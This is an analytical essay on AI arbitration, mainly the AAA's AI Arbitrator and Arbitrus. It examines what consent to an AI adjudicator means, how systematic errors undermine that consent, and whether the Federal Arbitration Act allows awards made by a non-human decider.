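# Consent, Appeal and Error Correction in AI Adjudication

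## How AI adjudication works and who offers it

In adjudication, someone settles a dispute by making a decision that binds the parties. In court, that person is a judge, whose power comes from the state. Arbitration is private adjudication, in which the parties agree to let an arbitrator decide, and the decision binds them because they agreed to it. They usually agree before any dispute arises, in a clause of the contract they later fight about (a pre-dispute agreement), but they can also agree afterward (a post-dispute agreement). Courts enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award, and can cancel it, or "set it aside", only on limited grounds. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 (FAA) supplies most of the law on this.

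An online tribunal can look much the same to a claimant, but it is a public body that receives claims and evidence, and often delivers its decisions, through a website. Its power comes from statute, so the person facing a claim usually cannot choose whether to take part.

In AI adjudication, an AI system produces the decision in a dispute, or a draft on which the decision is based. Both services described below are private. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that received 580,000 cases of all kinds in 2025, offers one, and a start-up offers the other, Arbitrus.

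### Research help, AI drafts and full automation

"AI arbitration" covers quite different arrangements. In the mildest, a human arbitrator decides the case and uses AI as a research assistant. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) gives the examples of sorting documents, suggesting search terms, spotting patterns across large files and finding relevant cases. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained*, arbitrators should generally disclose an outside tool when it materially affects the process or the reasoning behind their decision.

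With an AI-drafted award, the system writes the decision and the reasons for it, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it. The award is formally the human's. With a fully automated award, no human decides or approves the outcome.

An arbitrator can go from using AI for research to having it draft the award without telling anyone. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* covers a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. Without a giveaway such as an invented citation, the losing party may have no way of knowing that AI was used this way. Parties who openly choose an AI-drafted award at least know how it was written.

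### An invented example

The running example is an invented case. A subcontractor finishes its part of a building and bills the contractor $18,000. Under their contract, the contractor pays "within 30 days after receipt of payment from the owner". The owner never pays, and the question is whether the contractor still owes the money.

Suppose a construction contract says that the contractor will pay a subcontractor when the owner pays, and the owner never does. Most US courts would read the clause as fixing when payment is due, not whether it is due, so the contractor could wait a reasonable time for the owner's money but would then have to pay. If an AI system instead treated the owner's payment as a condition of the debt, it would dismiss the subcontractor's claim, and it would do the same in every other case with that clause.

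The mistake is a plausible one. Some contractors do write clauses that make the owner's payment an express condition, and many courts enforce those, so the system has confused two neighbouring kinds of wording. It is also a systematic error, meaning a mistake repeated in every case that shares some feature. A random error, by contrast, falls on cases without a pattern. And the dispute needs no witnesses, since it turns on one sentence in a document. That puts it well inside the range of cases for which the AAA built its system. (Nothing suggests that the AAA's system actually misreads such clauses. The error is part of the invention.)

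### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI Arbitrator to users on 3 November 2025. At first it took only two-party construction disputes, decided on documents with no hearing, as the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) explains. The AAA built it with QuantumBlack, the consultancy McKinsey's AI arm. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), no major arbitral institution had previously used an AI tool to generate awards.

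According to Mayer Brown, the training set contained more than 1,500 construction awards, which the American Arbitration Association (AAA) supplemented with examples labelled by experts. That is far too few documents to train a language model from scratch, so the awards were presumably used to adapt an existing general model. The design is "multi-agent", meaning that several AI components divide the work. The AAA also restricts the models to defined collections of text and uses retrieval, in which the system looks up passages and writes from them instead of relying on what it learned in training. The AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* presents these measures as a way to keep the legal reasoning accurate and consistent. However, a consistent system that misreads a payment clause would repeat the error for every subcontractor whose contract contains that clause.

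Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, the subcontractor starts a case by filing a brief account of the dispute on an online platform and stating what it wants. It attaches the contract's arbitration clause if that clause names the AAA. Otherwise, both sides must sign a new agreement to arbitrate. The subcontractor also pays $2,500, about 14% of an $18,000 claim, to cover the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor then has ten business days to agree to the process and file a short response. If the contractor refuses, the AAA refunds the $2,500, and the case moves to the ordinary human process if the contract already called for AAA arbitration.

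The claimant then submits its argument, evidence and any legal authority, the respondent does the same, and the claimant replies. Each turn lasts ten business days, and there is a further round if the respondent has filed a counterclaim. Either party may take one five-day extension at each stage. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only the "position, argument, and evidence" in those submissions. It is unclear whether this lets them rely on a point of law that neither party raised. On a strict reading, an arbitrator who knows how most courts treat the payment clause could not use that knowledge unless the subcontractor had argued the point. On a looser reading, which would be much better for a subcontractor without a lawyer, the arbitrator could still apply the law to the facts in the file.

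Next, the system summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authority, and each side confirms or edits the summary. The system then generates a wider summary of the case, with a timeline and the key issues, which the parties can also comment on. Their comments go to the human arbitrator. Mayer Brown notes that parties often feel the judge or arbitrator never properly understood them. This step gives them a way to check whether they have been understood. In the example, the summary accurately records that the contract has the clause, that the owner has not paid, and that the subcontractor believes it should be paid anyway, so the subcontractor approves it and nothing changes.

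The parties do not see the AI's legal analysis or the draft award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the system summarizes the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, then analyzes each issue, and the arbitrator can send comments on the analyses back to the AI. The outline of steps on the same web page has the parties validating a "case narrative and analysis", which could wrongly suggest that they see more. The system's mistake about the payment clause therefore enters just after the subcontractor's last chance to object.

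The system uses the analyses to draft an award with brief reasoning, including any damages, legal fees and division of costs. The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it, and the platform then notifies the parties. The AI Arbitrator picks the human arbitrator from the national roster of the American Arbitration Association (AAA). If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA replaces the arbitrator. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a leaflet from the launch, describes the human reviewer as "ultimately responsible" for catching the AI's errors, and the AAA gives reviewers special training.

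The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback, unless the AAA extends the time for unusual and exceptional reasons. The issue summaries, the analyses and the draft all come after that feedback, so the arbitrator has roughly a working week to edit, review and sign the award. That may be plenty for an $18,000 dispute over one clause. Researchers have studied how well human reviewers catch mistakes under such conditions.

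A party has ten business days after the award to ask for a correction, and only clerical, typographical or calculation errors qualify. If the award had said $1,800 where the arbitrator meant $18,000, the subcontractor could have it corrected. The arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision on the claim itself and the rules provide no appeal on the merits, so a dismissal based on a misreading of the contract stands.

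### What the parties agree to

By choosing the process, both sides consent to "have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision in the case", which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. In the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the version in force at launch, the consent clause covered only reviewing, validating and finalising, although another rule already allowed the human arbitrator to rewrite the draft. A later amendment added "revising as needed" to the clause.

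The rules' term "preliminary decision" is stronger than any phrase in the AAA's publicity. The AAA's web page says that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own" and mainly helps with analysis and summary. Both descriptions can be true, since a preliminary decision is not final, but someone who had read only the web page might be surprised to learn that the AI gives the first full answer on who wins. The rules' wording is the better guide because the rules bind the parties.

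Several less conspicuous terms come with the package:

- The version of the rules in force on the filing date governs the case. A company that writes the process into a contract today accepts whatever the rules have become by the time a dispute arises.
- Only the AAA may interpret the rules.
- Neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for anything they do or fail to do in the case.
- The parties promise not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify in a related lawsuit.

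That last promise is common in arbitration, where it protects arbitrators from being brought into court by losing parties. When an AI wrote the draft, it also means that a subcontractor who suspects the arbitrator signed without reading it has given up the most direct way to find out.

Parties who want less commitment can agree at the start that the award will be non-binding. It is then only advice, and neither side may cite it as evidence elsewhere.

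### Scope and savings

In July 2026 the AAA still offered its AI Arbitrator only for construction disputes, and it described cases as unsuitable if they were complex, involved large sums or several parties, or needed witness testimony. Its home page now lists commercial cases as eligible too, still with two parties and documents only. Mayer Brown observes that leaving out witnesses means the system never has to judge whether someone is telling the truth. The rules let a claimant ask for damages or an "other type of resolution", though a payment dispute is the obvious fit.

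In its launch leaflet, the AAA reported savings of 35% or more in cost and 20–25% in time, based on early testing. It now puts the cost saving at 35–45% and leaves the time saving unchanged. The AAA doesn't give the number of cases behind either figure or explain what it compared them with, and both figures cover only construction disputes. The savings are believable because the arbitrator bills fewer hours when there is no hearing and an AI does the summarising and drafting. But the figures measure only how quickly and cheaply awards are issued, so an AAA case that wrongly dismissed the subcontractor's claim could still improve both.

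The process is voluntary, and how many parties have volunteered is a separate matter.

### Arbitrus and full automation

Arbitrus works without a human arbitrator. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) present it as an end-to-end private arbitration service and argue that the Federal Arbitration Act gives private parties ample room to adopt one. The paper is promotional, as its title suggests. Gandall is the chief executive of Fortuna Arbitration, the company behind Arbitrus, and McLaren is its chief technology officer.

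They report that Arbitrus performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They ran it on 100 hypothetical disputes, graded the opinions it wrote, and reported no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two "ungrounded" sources. Even if these results are accurate, they don't show whether Arbitrus read the contracts correctly, which a losing party would care about most. In the running example, it could score perfectly on all three measures while misreading the payment clause and dismissing every subcontractor's claim.

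The price comparison also depends on the size of the dispute. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues estimate that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 for a case worth under $75,000 (21 hours at $500 an hour), and that Arbitrus could do it for half. That would still be more than a quarter of an $18,000 claim, and the flat $10,000 fee would be more than half. The AAA charges $2,500, including a human arbitrator. At the prices its makers advertised in 2025, full automation is not necessarily cheaper for small disputes.

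The AAA is skeptical of AI adjudication. In a video quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it says that "no one is going to trust an AI arbitrator" that returns an answer seconds after someone presses a button. The AAA has a commercial interest in that opinion, since it has always supplied human arbitrators.

Arbitrus is more cautious than the AAA about giving parties a preview of a ruling. Kieffaber had earlier imagined a system that would tell people in advance whether an act was legal and later rule accordingly. Arbitrus does not offer such advice, because the FAA forbids partiality in an arbitrator and Arbitrus's makers regard it as unsettled whether privately advising one side beforehand would count. The AAA sells a similar kind of preview, the Resolution Simulator, which runs on the AI Arbitrator and gives a single party a non-binding simulated decision before anyone files a case. The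 American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* stresses that the two tools are separate, and no human arbitrator corrects a simulation, so the result does not guarantee what an award would be. It could still be very useful to a contractor that has used the same payment clause in hundreds of subcontracts. One simulation might show how the system would apply that clause, and the contractor could then decide in each dispute whether to agree to the AI Arbitrator. Each subcontractor, with a single $18,000 bill to collect, would have to run its own simulation to learn the same thing.

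## What makes consent to an AI adjudicator meaningful

### Five agreements in one

When the subcontractor in the running example opts in to the AI Arbitrator, it agrees to at least five things at once: to leave the courts, to let an AI system with a human arbitrator behind it decide the case, to have the decision made on documents with no hearing, to have nobody reconsider the merits afterwards, and to hand over the papers in its case. A party could sensibly want some of these and not others. The law professor Nancy Kim (2014), in *Boilerplate and Consent*, calls consent "scattershot, and variable". A shopper may agree to a store's prices and return policy without agreeing to the clause that forbids complaints about the store.

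Leaving the courts is the most familiar part of what a party to AI arbitration agrees to. *Consent and Dispute Resolution Clauses* (Kim, 2025) explains that the law lets parties replace the default rules for their deal, including the rules for resolving disputes. According to Margaret Jane Radin's *Boilerplate* (2013), a claimant who leaves the courts loses the jury, any public record of the decision, and the chance to join a class action. Radin adds that most people don't know what arbitration is. Someone who does know, and is glad to avoid a jury, may still want a person to decide. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) allows for this, since a contractor already bound to AAA arbitration can still refuse the AI process.

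The choice of decider is also separate from the choice of method, although the AI Arbitrator combines them. Two firms might accept a human's decision based on documents alone, or might trust an AI system but want an hour to argue their case to it. The rules allow a party to object to the human arbitrator, but they contain no procedure for objecting to the AI system.

Parties can also accept an AI adjudicator without giving up every later challenge. Under the AAA's non-binding option, two firms can get an answer from the AI Arbitrator and keep their right to litigate.

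That leaves the case file. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the system's training on past awards as protecting confidentiality. The parties to those older cases had agreed to arbitrate, presumably without any thought of training an AI system. The current rules promise confidentiality and "limited and secure" AI access to case data, but they do not cover whether the AAA may train later versions on new awards. Keeping a secret and having permission to use it are different things. A subcontractor might be satisfied that no outsider will ever see its name and still object to its dispute improving a commercial product. (Data-protection law has its own rules on consent of this kind.)

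### Authorizing and going along

Medicine has had the same trouble with the word "consent", which can mean a patient's decision or a signature on a hospital form. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp separated the two in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book on the subject. In their first sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorization, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorizes a professional to do something. In their second sense, it is whatever satisfies the institution's rules, which might require a disclosure, a witness or a one-day wait.

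Authorizing something takes more than complying with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't given the principal permission, and Faden and Beauchamp think patients often yield to a doctor's order in the same way, without using any authority of their own. A subscriber who clicks past a box of terms to watch a film is doing something similar.

Either kind of consent can occur without the other. In one example, nineteen-year-old Carol talks at length with the surgeons and her friends, then agrees to give a kidney to her twin sister. Carol has authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect because the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one. The reverse happens when a patient signs a form without understanding it. Hospital staff call collecting such signatures "consenting the patient".

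Institutions rely on formally valid consent because they can monitor it. The American Arbitration Association can check that both parties indicated agreement on its platform, but it can't easily check what they thought they were agreeing to. The practical task is therefore to write rules that make a valid click decent evidence of real authorization.

*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges autonomous authorization as the standard for consent to clinical research and, as its title suggests, looks to the fairness of the transaction instead. On a view like that, an agreement could bind a subcontractor that understood little, so long as the AAA dealt with it fairly. The two standards may have similar results in AI adjudication, because only the provider is in a position to know how often its system gets cases wrong, and a fair dealer would presumably tell its customers.

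### The conditions

*Relative Consent and Contract Law* (Kim, 2017) divides consent to a contract into three parts: an intentional act, voluntariness and knowledge. For someone choosing an AI adjudicator, these become five conditions that are more practical.

Disclosure means that the provider tells the party the facts that could change its decision. Faden and Beauchamp point out that consent can be informed without disclosure, since a physician who needs an operation may already know everything relevant. A construction lawyer who has been through fifty ordinary arbitrations is in much the same position. Almost nobody knows a new AI system that well, because only the provider has watched it decide many cases. Lawyers tell each other about human arbitrators, but a new system has no such reputation yet.

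The party also has to understand what it has been told. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that competence and free choice are not enough for valid consent, because the person must also understand what she is authorizing. The subcontractor doesn't need to know how a language model works, but it should be able to explain who produces the first answer, what the human arbitrator does with that answer, and what happens if the award misreads the contract. The AAA's web page is a poor guide to who produces the first answer.

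A real alternative is another route that the party could take. If the contract already names the AAA, its ordinary process is a real alternative for a subcontractor who can afford it. In consumer markets, shopping elsewhere often isn't one. Kim observes that someone who dislikes Apple's fine print gains nothing by buying a Samsung phone, because Samsung's terms are no better.

A party that agrees to AI adjudication after the dispute has arisen knows what it is agreeing about. *What Does it Mean to Consent?*, the first chapter of Kim's *Consentability* (2019), treats knowledge as perhaps the hardest condition to assess, especially when time passes between the agreement and the thing agreed to. When the subcontractor signs the building contract, it cannot tell whether a future dispute will be about one sentence of the contract or a collapsed wall. After the owner fails to pay, the subcontractor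 can ask how the system handles the sentence in dispute. The advantage of agreeing early is that neither side yet knows who will want a quick decision. Once there is a dispute, the contractor, which still has the money, may prefer a slow decision and refuse AI adjudication.

The last condition is a way out, either before the award or after it. Under the AAA's rules, the respondent is free to leave at the start. Once both sides have joined, a case leaves the platform only if both agree to remove it, if it involves more than two parties, or if the AAA decides that it doesn't fit. A claimant can in effect abandon its case by filing no submission. The AAA then closes the file, unless there is a counterclaim, and keeps the $2,500. If a respondent stops taking part, the case still proceeds to an award.

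How strictly to apply all this depends on the stakes. In Kim's lecture slides, also titled *What Does It Mean to Consent?*, an act is "consentable" if a person can validly consent to it and the law allows it. *A Consentability Framework* (2019), a later chapter of the book, asks when the state should stop people from consenting at all, and bases its answer on autonomy, which consent exists to protect. Eric Zacks (2020), in *Contract Consentability*, applies the framework to consumer contracts. These contracts threaten money rather than the body, so they rank low on Kim's scale of threats. But a thirty-year mortgage or a cycle of payday loans can restrict a person's life for years, and Zacks thinks such deals may call for more robust consent. By that measure, an $18,000 billing dispute between two firms needs fairly modest consent, and an eviction needs much more.

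### Fine print and its defenders

Radin's view of standard terms is much harsher. Kim's essay explains Radin's two main categories. In "sheer ignorance", people have not consented because they don't know that they are losing a right, or that anything is happening at all. In "problematic consent", something gets in the way of an informed choice, as when a user clicks "I agree" without reading. Radin also holds that some rights should not be for sale, or not entirely. *Regulation Through Boilerplate* (Omri Ben-Shahar, 2014) describes Radin's remedy as voiding boilerplate altogether, letting the ordinary law fill the gap, and adding a new tort to deter firms from trying again. Mandatory arbitration clauses would disappear from mass-market contracts.

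Ben-Shahar defends the fine print, arguing that people understand simple agreements no better. Someone who buys a neighbour's bicycle for $120 also accepts a large body of law about warranties, damages and courts that they have never seen. He argues that better disclosure won't fix this, because the decisions are hard and take expertise that consumers don't have. He adds that terms that save a company money let it charge less, which most buyers would prefer.

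Kim answers the bicycle point well. Legislatures and courts write the background rules to suit reasonable parties, but a company drafts its form to suit itself, so not knowing the form's terms is more dangerous than not knowing the background rules. The same is true of a clause that replaces a court with an AI system the company chose. The argument about price is harder to settle. Ben-Shahar relies on standard economic theory, and Kim relies on the lack of evidence that the savings reach customers. The subcontractor can at least see what it gets for opting in, because the AAA quotes it a fee.

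Kim's best evidence on disclosure comes from car safety ratings. In 2001, thirty sport utility vehicle models had only one or two stars for rollover resistance, and one had four. By 2005, with the ratings public, twenty-four models had four stars and only one had as few as two. According to Kim, the ratings worked because buyers could understand and compare them. Most contract terms can't be reduced to a number like that, but an AI adjudicator's accuracy might be.

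Radin objected in *What Boilerplate Said* (2014) that Ben-Shahar was wrong to treat a strong doctrine of autonomy as the focus of her book. The two are closer on disclosure, because Radin accepts that people's limits as readers and decision-makers undermine it, in an abstract that appears in Public Citizen's *Radin Essay on Ben-Shahar's & Schneider's Book on Disclosure*.

In Public Citizen's *Michelle Boardman Reviews Margaret Radin's Boilerplate*, Boardman, a third law professor, makes what may be the most useful criticism, that Radin argues in terms of consent but the remedy concerns welfare. An accurate, cheap AI adjudicator with a proper appeal could serve a subscriber well even if she never noticed the clause, and an inaccurate one could harm a party that read every word. Consent matters most when the process is final and nobody outside knows how accurate it is.

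### Hard cases

The easiest of the hard cases is a contractor and a subcontractor who both have lawyers and who choose the AI Arbitrator after the owner has failed to pay. They know what the dispute is about, they can afford the ordinary process, and their lawyers can explain the rules. The subcontractor's lawyer would also cite the cases on payment clauses in the submission, so the human arbitrator would see the right answer even if the AI system got it wrong. This is about as good as consent to arbitration gets, but it is still incomplete, because no lawyer can advise on an error that the provider hasn't found. If the contractor has privately run the AAA's Resolution Simulator on the same clause, it also has information that the subcontractor lacks.

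A subscriber who clicks "I agree" is far from giving meaningful consent to an AI adjudicator. Suppose a phone company's terms send every dispute to an AI arbitrator. The AAA's tool doesn't yet take consumer cases, but the law firm Travers Smith names insurance and consumer contracts as prime candidates for expansion. The subscriber knows the monthly price, but she doesn't know that she has given up her right to go to court, or who or what would decide her dispute. She has consented to the phone service. She may also have consented to the clause in the institutional sense, if courts treat her click as enough and the term as fair. Kim would require "specific assent" to any term that takes a right from the customer, so a general click would not cover it.

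The company could also ask her again once there is a dispute. It is not clear whether the AAA's rules already work this way. Read literally, they let any respondent decline the AI process, with no exception for one who accepted AI in the contract. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) treats agreement in advance as sufficient.

Better information does not help a tenant who wants her deposit back and already understands her two options, an AI ruling in two weeks or a court date in a year. Zacks discusses a similar bind, a car loan at over 20% interest for a borrower whom no other lender will accept. If half of such borrowers default, clearly disclosing this still won't deter someone who needs a car to get to work. Banning the loans would deny them to the half who would have repaid, and borrowers would still need cars.

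A tenant offered an AI ruling in two weeks instead of a court hearing in a year can benefit from accepting it, provided the year's wait would have existed anyway. The offer looks worse if the body making it also controls the queue, as a government does when it underfunds its courts. In either case, her acceptance is very weak evidence of the ruling's quality, since a year's wait would push people toward quite a bad one. It would help her most to be able to take the AI ruling and keep her court date, because a mistake would then do her little harm. But the landlord would presumably want the same right, and the quick ruling would then settle less.

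In the next case, a party agrees to the process because a human will decide, but the human signs the AI's draft without reading it. The arbitrator has departed from the process the party authorized, rather than made a mistake within it. Faden and Beauchamp allow for broad or narrow authorizations, and this one specifically required a human decision. If the provider already knew that its arbitrators don't read the drafts, the consent was defective from the start. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that apparent consent may not bind someone whom others have deceived or misled about the arrangement.

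A party that cares about human review is relying on the AAA to enforce it. The AAA can remove an arbitrator who fails to act with diligence, but the party would have to learn of the failure before the award, and it only ever sees the signed result. The party has also promised not to call the arbitrator as a witness.

Finally, the provider may replace the system with a newer model between the agreement and the decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) fixes the version of its rules on the day of filing, but the rules do not mention the version of the AI system. The AAA's *Release Notes* for release 1.6 describe broad changes, including to AI-assisted review, so such updates are ordinary. If a building contract names the AI Arbitrator and a dispute arises three years later, the system that decides it might be very different from the one available when the parties signed, even if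 the name is the same.

A party can knowingly accept "whatever system the AAA is using at the time", and that broad authorization covers upgrades. A party that relied on one system's test results has agreed to something narrower. A new model's better average accuracy does little to justify extending that consent, because the model may do worse on that party's kind of case. Suppose the old system decides 10% of all cases wrongly but only 5% of those with a particular payment clause, while the new one decides 6% of all cases wrongly, including every case with that clause. Most parties gain from the change, but a subcontractor with a valid claim under that clause loses it. The obvious remedy is to tell both sides about the change and let either withdraw.

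### Does accepting a procedure mean accepting its mistakes?

People who lose in arbitration often hear that they chose it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The losing party freely agreed to this procedure.
2. It knew that the procedure, like any other, sometimes gives a wrong result.
3. Whoever agrees to a procedure with that knowledge accepts its results, including the wrong ones.
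4. This award came out of that procedure, properly carried out.

Therefore the losing party accepted this award, even if it is wrong, and has no complaint.

The case of the subscriber shows that the first premise is false, and the case of the unread signature shows that the fourth is false. It is harder to say whether the third is true, and the answer depends on the kind of mistake.

The argument is strongest for a coin toss. Suppose two sisters toss for their mother's piano. Each knows that she has an even chance, and the loser can't object that she deserved the piano more, because they agreed not to decide on that basis. The agreement can hold even if the coin has a hidden fault. If it lands heads 70% of the time, but neither sister knows this and they pick sides on a whim, each still has an even chance before she picks. The toss becomes unfair only if one of them knew about the bias and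 called heads.

Now suppose the subcontractor has a sound claim and a human arbitrator from a panel that decides one case in ten wrongly, with no pattern to the mistakes. Its $18,000 claim is then worth about $16,200 before fees. If it knows this and goes ahead because a court would cost more than the difference, it has knowingly taken the risk, and the third premise looks right. But it has accepted only the risk of honest error by someone doing the job. Faden and Beauchamp set the same limit. In their account, a person who authorizes an act takes on responsibility for its consequences only if whoever carries it out does so responsibly and without negligence.

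Suppose that the AI system's provider tests it on 1,000 past cases and finds 100 wrong results. The provider correctly publishes an error rate of 10%, but nobody has noticed that the 100 errors include all 60 cases with the subcontractor's payment clause. The other 940 cases contain 40 errors, a rate of about 4%. The subcontractor believes it is taking a one-in-ten risk when it is certain to lose.

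A defender of the argument can reply that this is true of any risk. Facts that nobody knows yet may determine the result of a medical test, and people still consent to treatment on the odds. Given what the subcontractor knew, one in ten was the right estimate, and it accepted those odds. That reply is partly correct. An undiscovered error doesn't show that the consent was defective when the subcontractor gave it. If nobody could reasonably have known about the error, the subcontractor's choice was as informed as anyone's could be.

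Either sister could have picked either side of the coin, but in a dispute over this clause the subcontractor is always the one claiming payment, so the system's hidden fault always costs subcontractors money and benefits contractors. A contractor that tries its standard clause on the Resolution Simulator may discover the pattern, which puts it in the same position as the sister who knows about the coin. The provider could have looked for such a pattern by sorting its 100 wrong results by type of clause. If it never looked, it is hard to say that it ran the procedure with care, and then the fourth premise fails along with the third. Once it has found the fault, anyone who opts in without being told about it is taking a risk that the provider knows is far larger than the published one.

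### What the parties would need to know

For the argument to hold against a losing party, that party would need error rates for its own type of case, because an overall rate is misleading when errors cluster in certain types. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says in its material on the system's design that it monitors performance continuously, but neither its rules nor its public question-and-answer pages give an error rate. Producing one takes work because someone has to decide independently what the right result was. Kim imagines a company telling its customers that 200 of them had to arbitrate over a given period and that 2 won. This win rate is easier to compile and would get a reader's attention, but it doesn't measure errors, since the 198 who lost may have had bad claims.

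Parties would also need the reversal rate, which is how often the human arbitrator changes the outcome in the AI's draft. Travers Smith suggests that parties would be interested to learn, in each case, whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The reversal rate is hard to interpret without an error rate, because a reversal rate of 2% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them. If 100 drafts in 1,000 are wrong and arbitrators change the outcome in 20, they will issue at least 80 wrong awards.

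Both figures apply to only one version of the system, so they would need a date and a version number. A party that had relied on them would need to be told before the decision if that version were replaced.

Even all of this would not reveal an undiscovered systematic error, since the provider can report separately only on the categories it has thought to test. But it can promise in advance to tell past and current parties when it finds a new error. The subcontractor would then be accepting the known risks and any unknown ones that the provider has promised to look for and report, which a firm with a lawyer could reasonably do.

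Ben-Shahar would doubt, probably rightly, that anyone else could make it, but also notes that people often choose well without expertise by relying on advice, ratings and reputations. Trade associations, tenants' groups and lawyers could read the error tables and turn them into ratings like the rollover stars. Those would help the subcontractor even if it had no lawyer, and perhaps the tenant if her choice were less lopsided. The subscriber wouldn't look up a rating for a clause she doesn't know is there.

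## Whether parties may choose a decider that is not a person

Two firms could choose an AI system with all of that information and still not get a binding result. Suppose the contractor and the subcontractor agree to a fully automated award, and the subcontractor wins its $18,000. If the contractor refuses to pay, the subcontractor needs a court to enforce the award. Lawyers disagree about whether a US court can do that when no person made the decision.

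### The argument from consent

The argument for letting parties choose a machine is that an arbitrator's power comes from their agreement. They may pick whomever they trust, and they may drop the hearing, keep the case private or limit what the arbitrator can award. On this view, if they both trust an AI system, they may pick that too.

Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, develop this argument under the FAA. They point out that courts already accept unusual arrangements such as "baseball" arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's final offer. They also quote Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, who wrote in a 1994 case that parties can stipulate to whatever procedures they want, short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully", by "a panel of three monkeys". The remark is a poor precedent for AI arbitration because Posner was joking, human arbitrators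 had decided the case, and the only non-human deciders he listed are the ones he was unsure about.

Nobody in this debate denies that the firms may make the agreement. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) compares it to a coin toss. If two people agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin and both honour the result, the dispute ends without any need for the law. A legal problem arises only when the loser refuses. The lawyer Ted Folkman makes the same distinction in his Letters Blogatory post *The Robot Arbitrator Can’t Issue Confirmable Awards*. He says that people may submit their disputes to a "robot arbitrator" and obey it, but they can't thereby make the state enforce its decisions.

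Even without an enforceable award, a subcontractor that won could presumably sue the contractor for breaking its promise to accept the ruling, since Evans thinks the parties to a coin toss are still bound by their contract. But the firms went to arbitration to avoid an ordinary lawsuit, and this would be one, with ordinary contract defences. If the subcontractor lost because the system misread its payment clause, the lack of an enforceable award might let it take the claim to court, although the contractor would reply that the subcontractor had promised to accept the result.

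### What the Federal Arbitration Act covers

The FAA doesn't define "arbitration" or "arbitrator". Section 2 makes an agreement "to settle by arbitration a controversy" enforceable. Section 9 requires courts to confirm an award, making it a court judgment, unless one of the Act's few grounds for cancelling or changing it applies.

Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Forced Robot Arbitration* (2024) that section 2 covers only disputes that a person decides. Horton starts with the text, which the Supreme Court reads as ordinary readers would have when Congress passed the law, often consulting old dictionaries. The 1910 edition of Black's Law Dictionary defined arbitration as a decision by "one or more unofficial persons" chosen by the parties, and other dictionaries of the period also referred to persons. "Person" meant a human being as distinguished from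 a thing.

Horton claims only that this particular word already required a person in 1925. He does not argue that the law can't apply to something nobody had imagined then. Courts routinely apply old statutes to new inventions. If they didn't, as one appeals court remarked, a 1930 law about motor cars could not cover Volkswagens.

Evans, a Boston lawyer, reads the word the same way but adds a weaker argument. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear permission from Congress before a federal agency takes on a matter of vast economic and political significance. Evans thinks enforcing AI awards is such a matter and that courts need the same clear permission. But the doctrine restrains agencies, as Evans acknowledges, and no agency is involved when a judge confirms an $18,000 award between two firms.

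The rest of the Act offers some clues. Section 5 lets a court appoint a replacement arbitrator, who then acts as if "he or they" had been named in the agreement. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on similar words in patent law, "himself or herself", to hold that an AI system cannot be an inventor. But the patent statute also calls inventors individuals, as Horton admits, and the FAA does not use that word. Section 7 lets arbitrators summon witnesses to "attend before them", and Evans and Folkman find it hard to imagine witnesses attending before software. Section 9 does not require arbitrators to sign their awards, although Evans cites it for that. The passage on signatures that Folkman quotes from the Act concerns witness summonses.

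Evans and Folkman rely most on section 10, which lists grounds for cancelling an award that are human failings, such as corruption, evident partiality and misconduct. Horton also cites the section, but mainly to support the dictionary definitions. Evans warns of a "vacatur gap": if the Act covered AI awards, a system could produce biased or invented results and a court would have no fitting ground for cancelling them.

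Folkman uses the same section more carefully. He thinks people have abilities that software can't have, but he doesn't rest the argument on that, because many readers disagree and the debate would never end. Instead, he considers what can go wrong with an arbitrator and observes that the problems listed in the Act are those of a person. Evans relies partly on the claim that today's AI systems match patterns without understanding, so the argument is weaker if that description is wrong.

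Section 10 is somewhat less decisive than Evans and Folkman suggest. Its first ground, that an award was "procured by corruption, fraud, or undue means", can describe what a party did. A contractor who bribed an engineer to alter the system would have procured the award by corruption, even with no human arbitrator. Another ground, that the arbitrators exceeded their powers, could fairly describe a system that ruled on a claim nobody had submitted. The grounds of partiality and misconduct do fit people much better.

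Broyde and Mei accept that an AI system is incapable of misconduct but draw the opposite conclusion, that its use keeps the process sound. That doesn't follow, because a system with no motives can still overlook a decisive document, and the party who sent it is harmed just as much. For the subcontractor with the misread payment clause, though, the gap changes little, because courts generally don't cancel awards for mistakes of law, whether a person or a machine made them.

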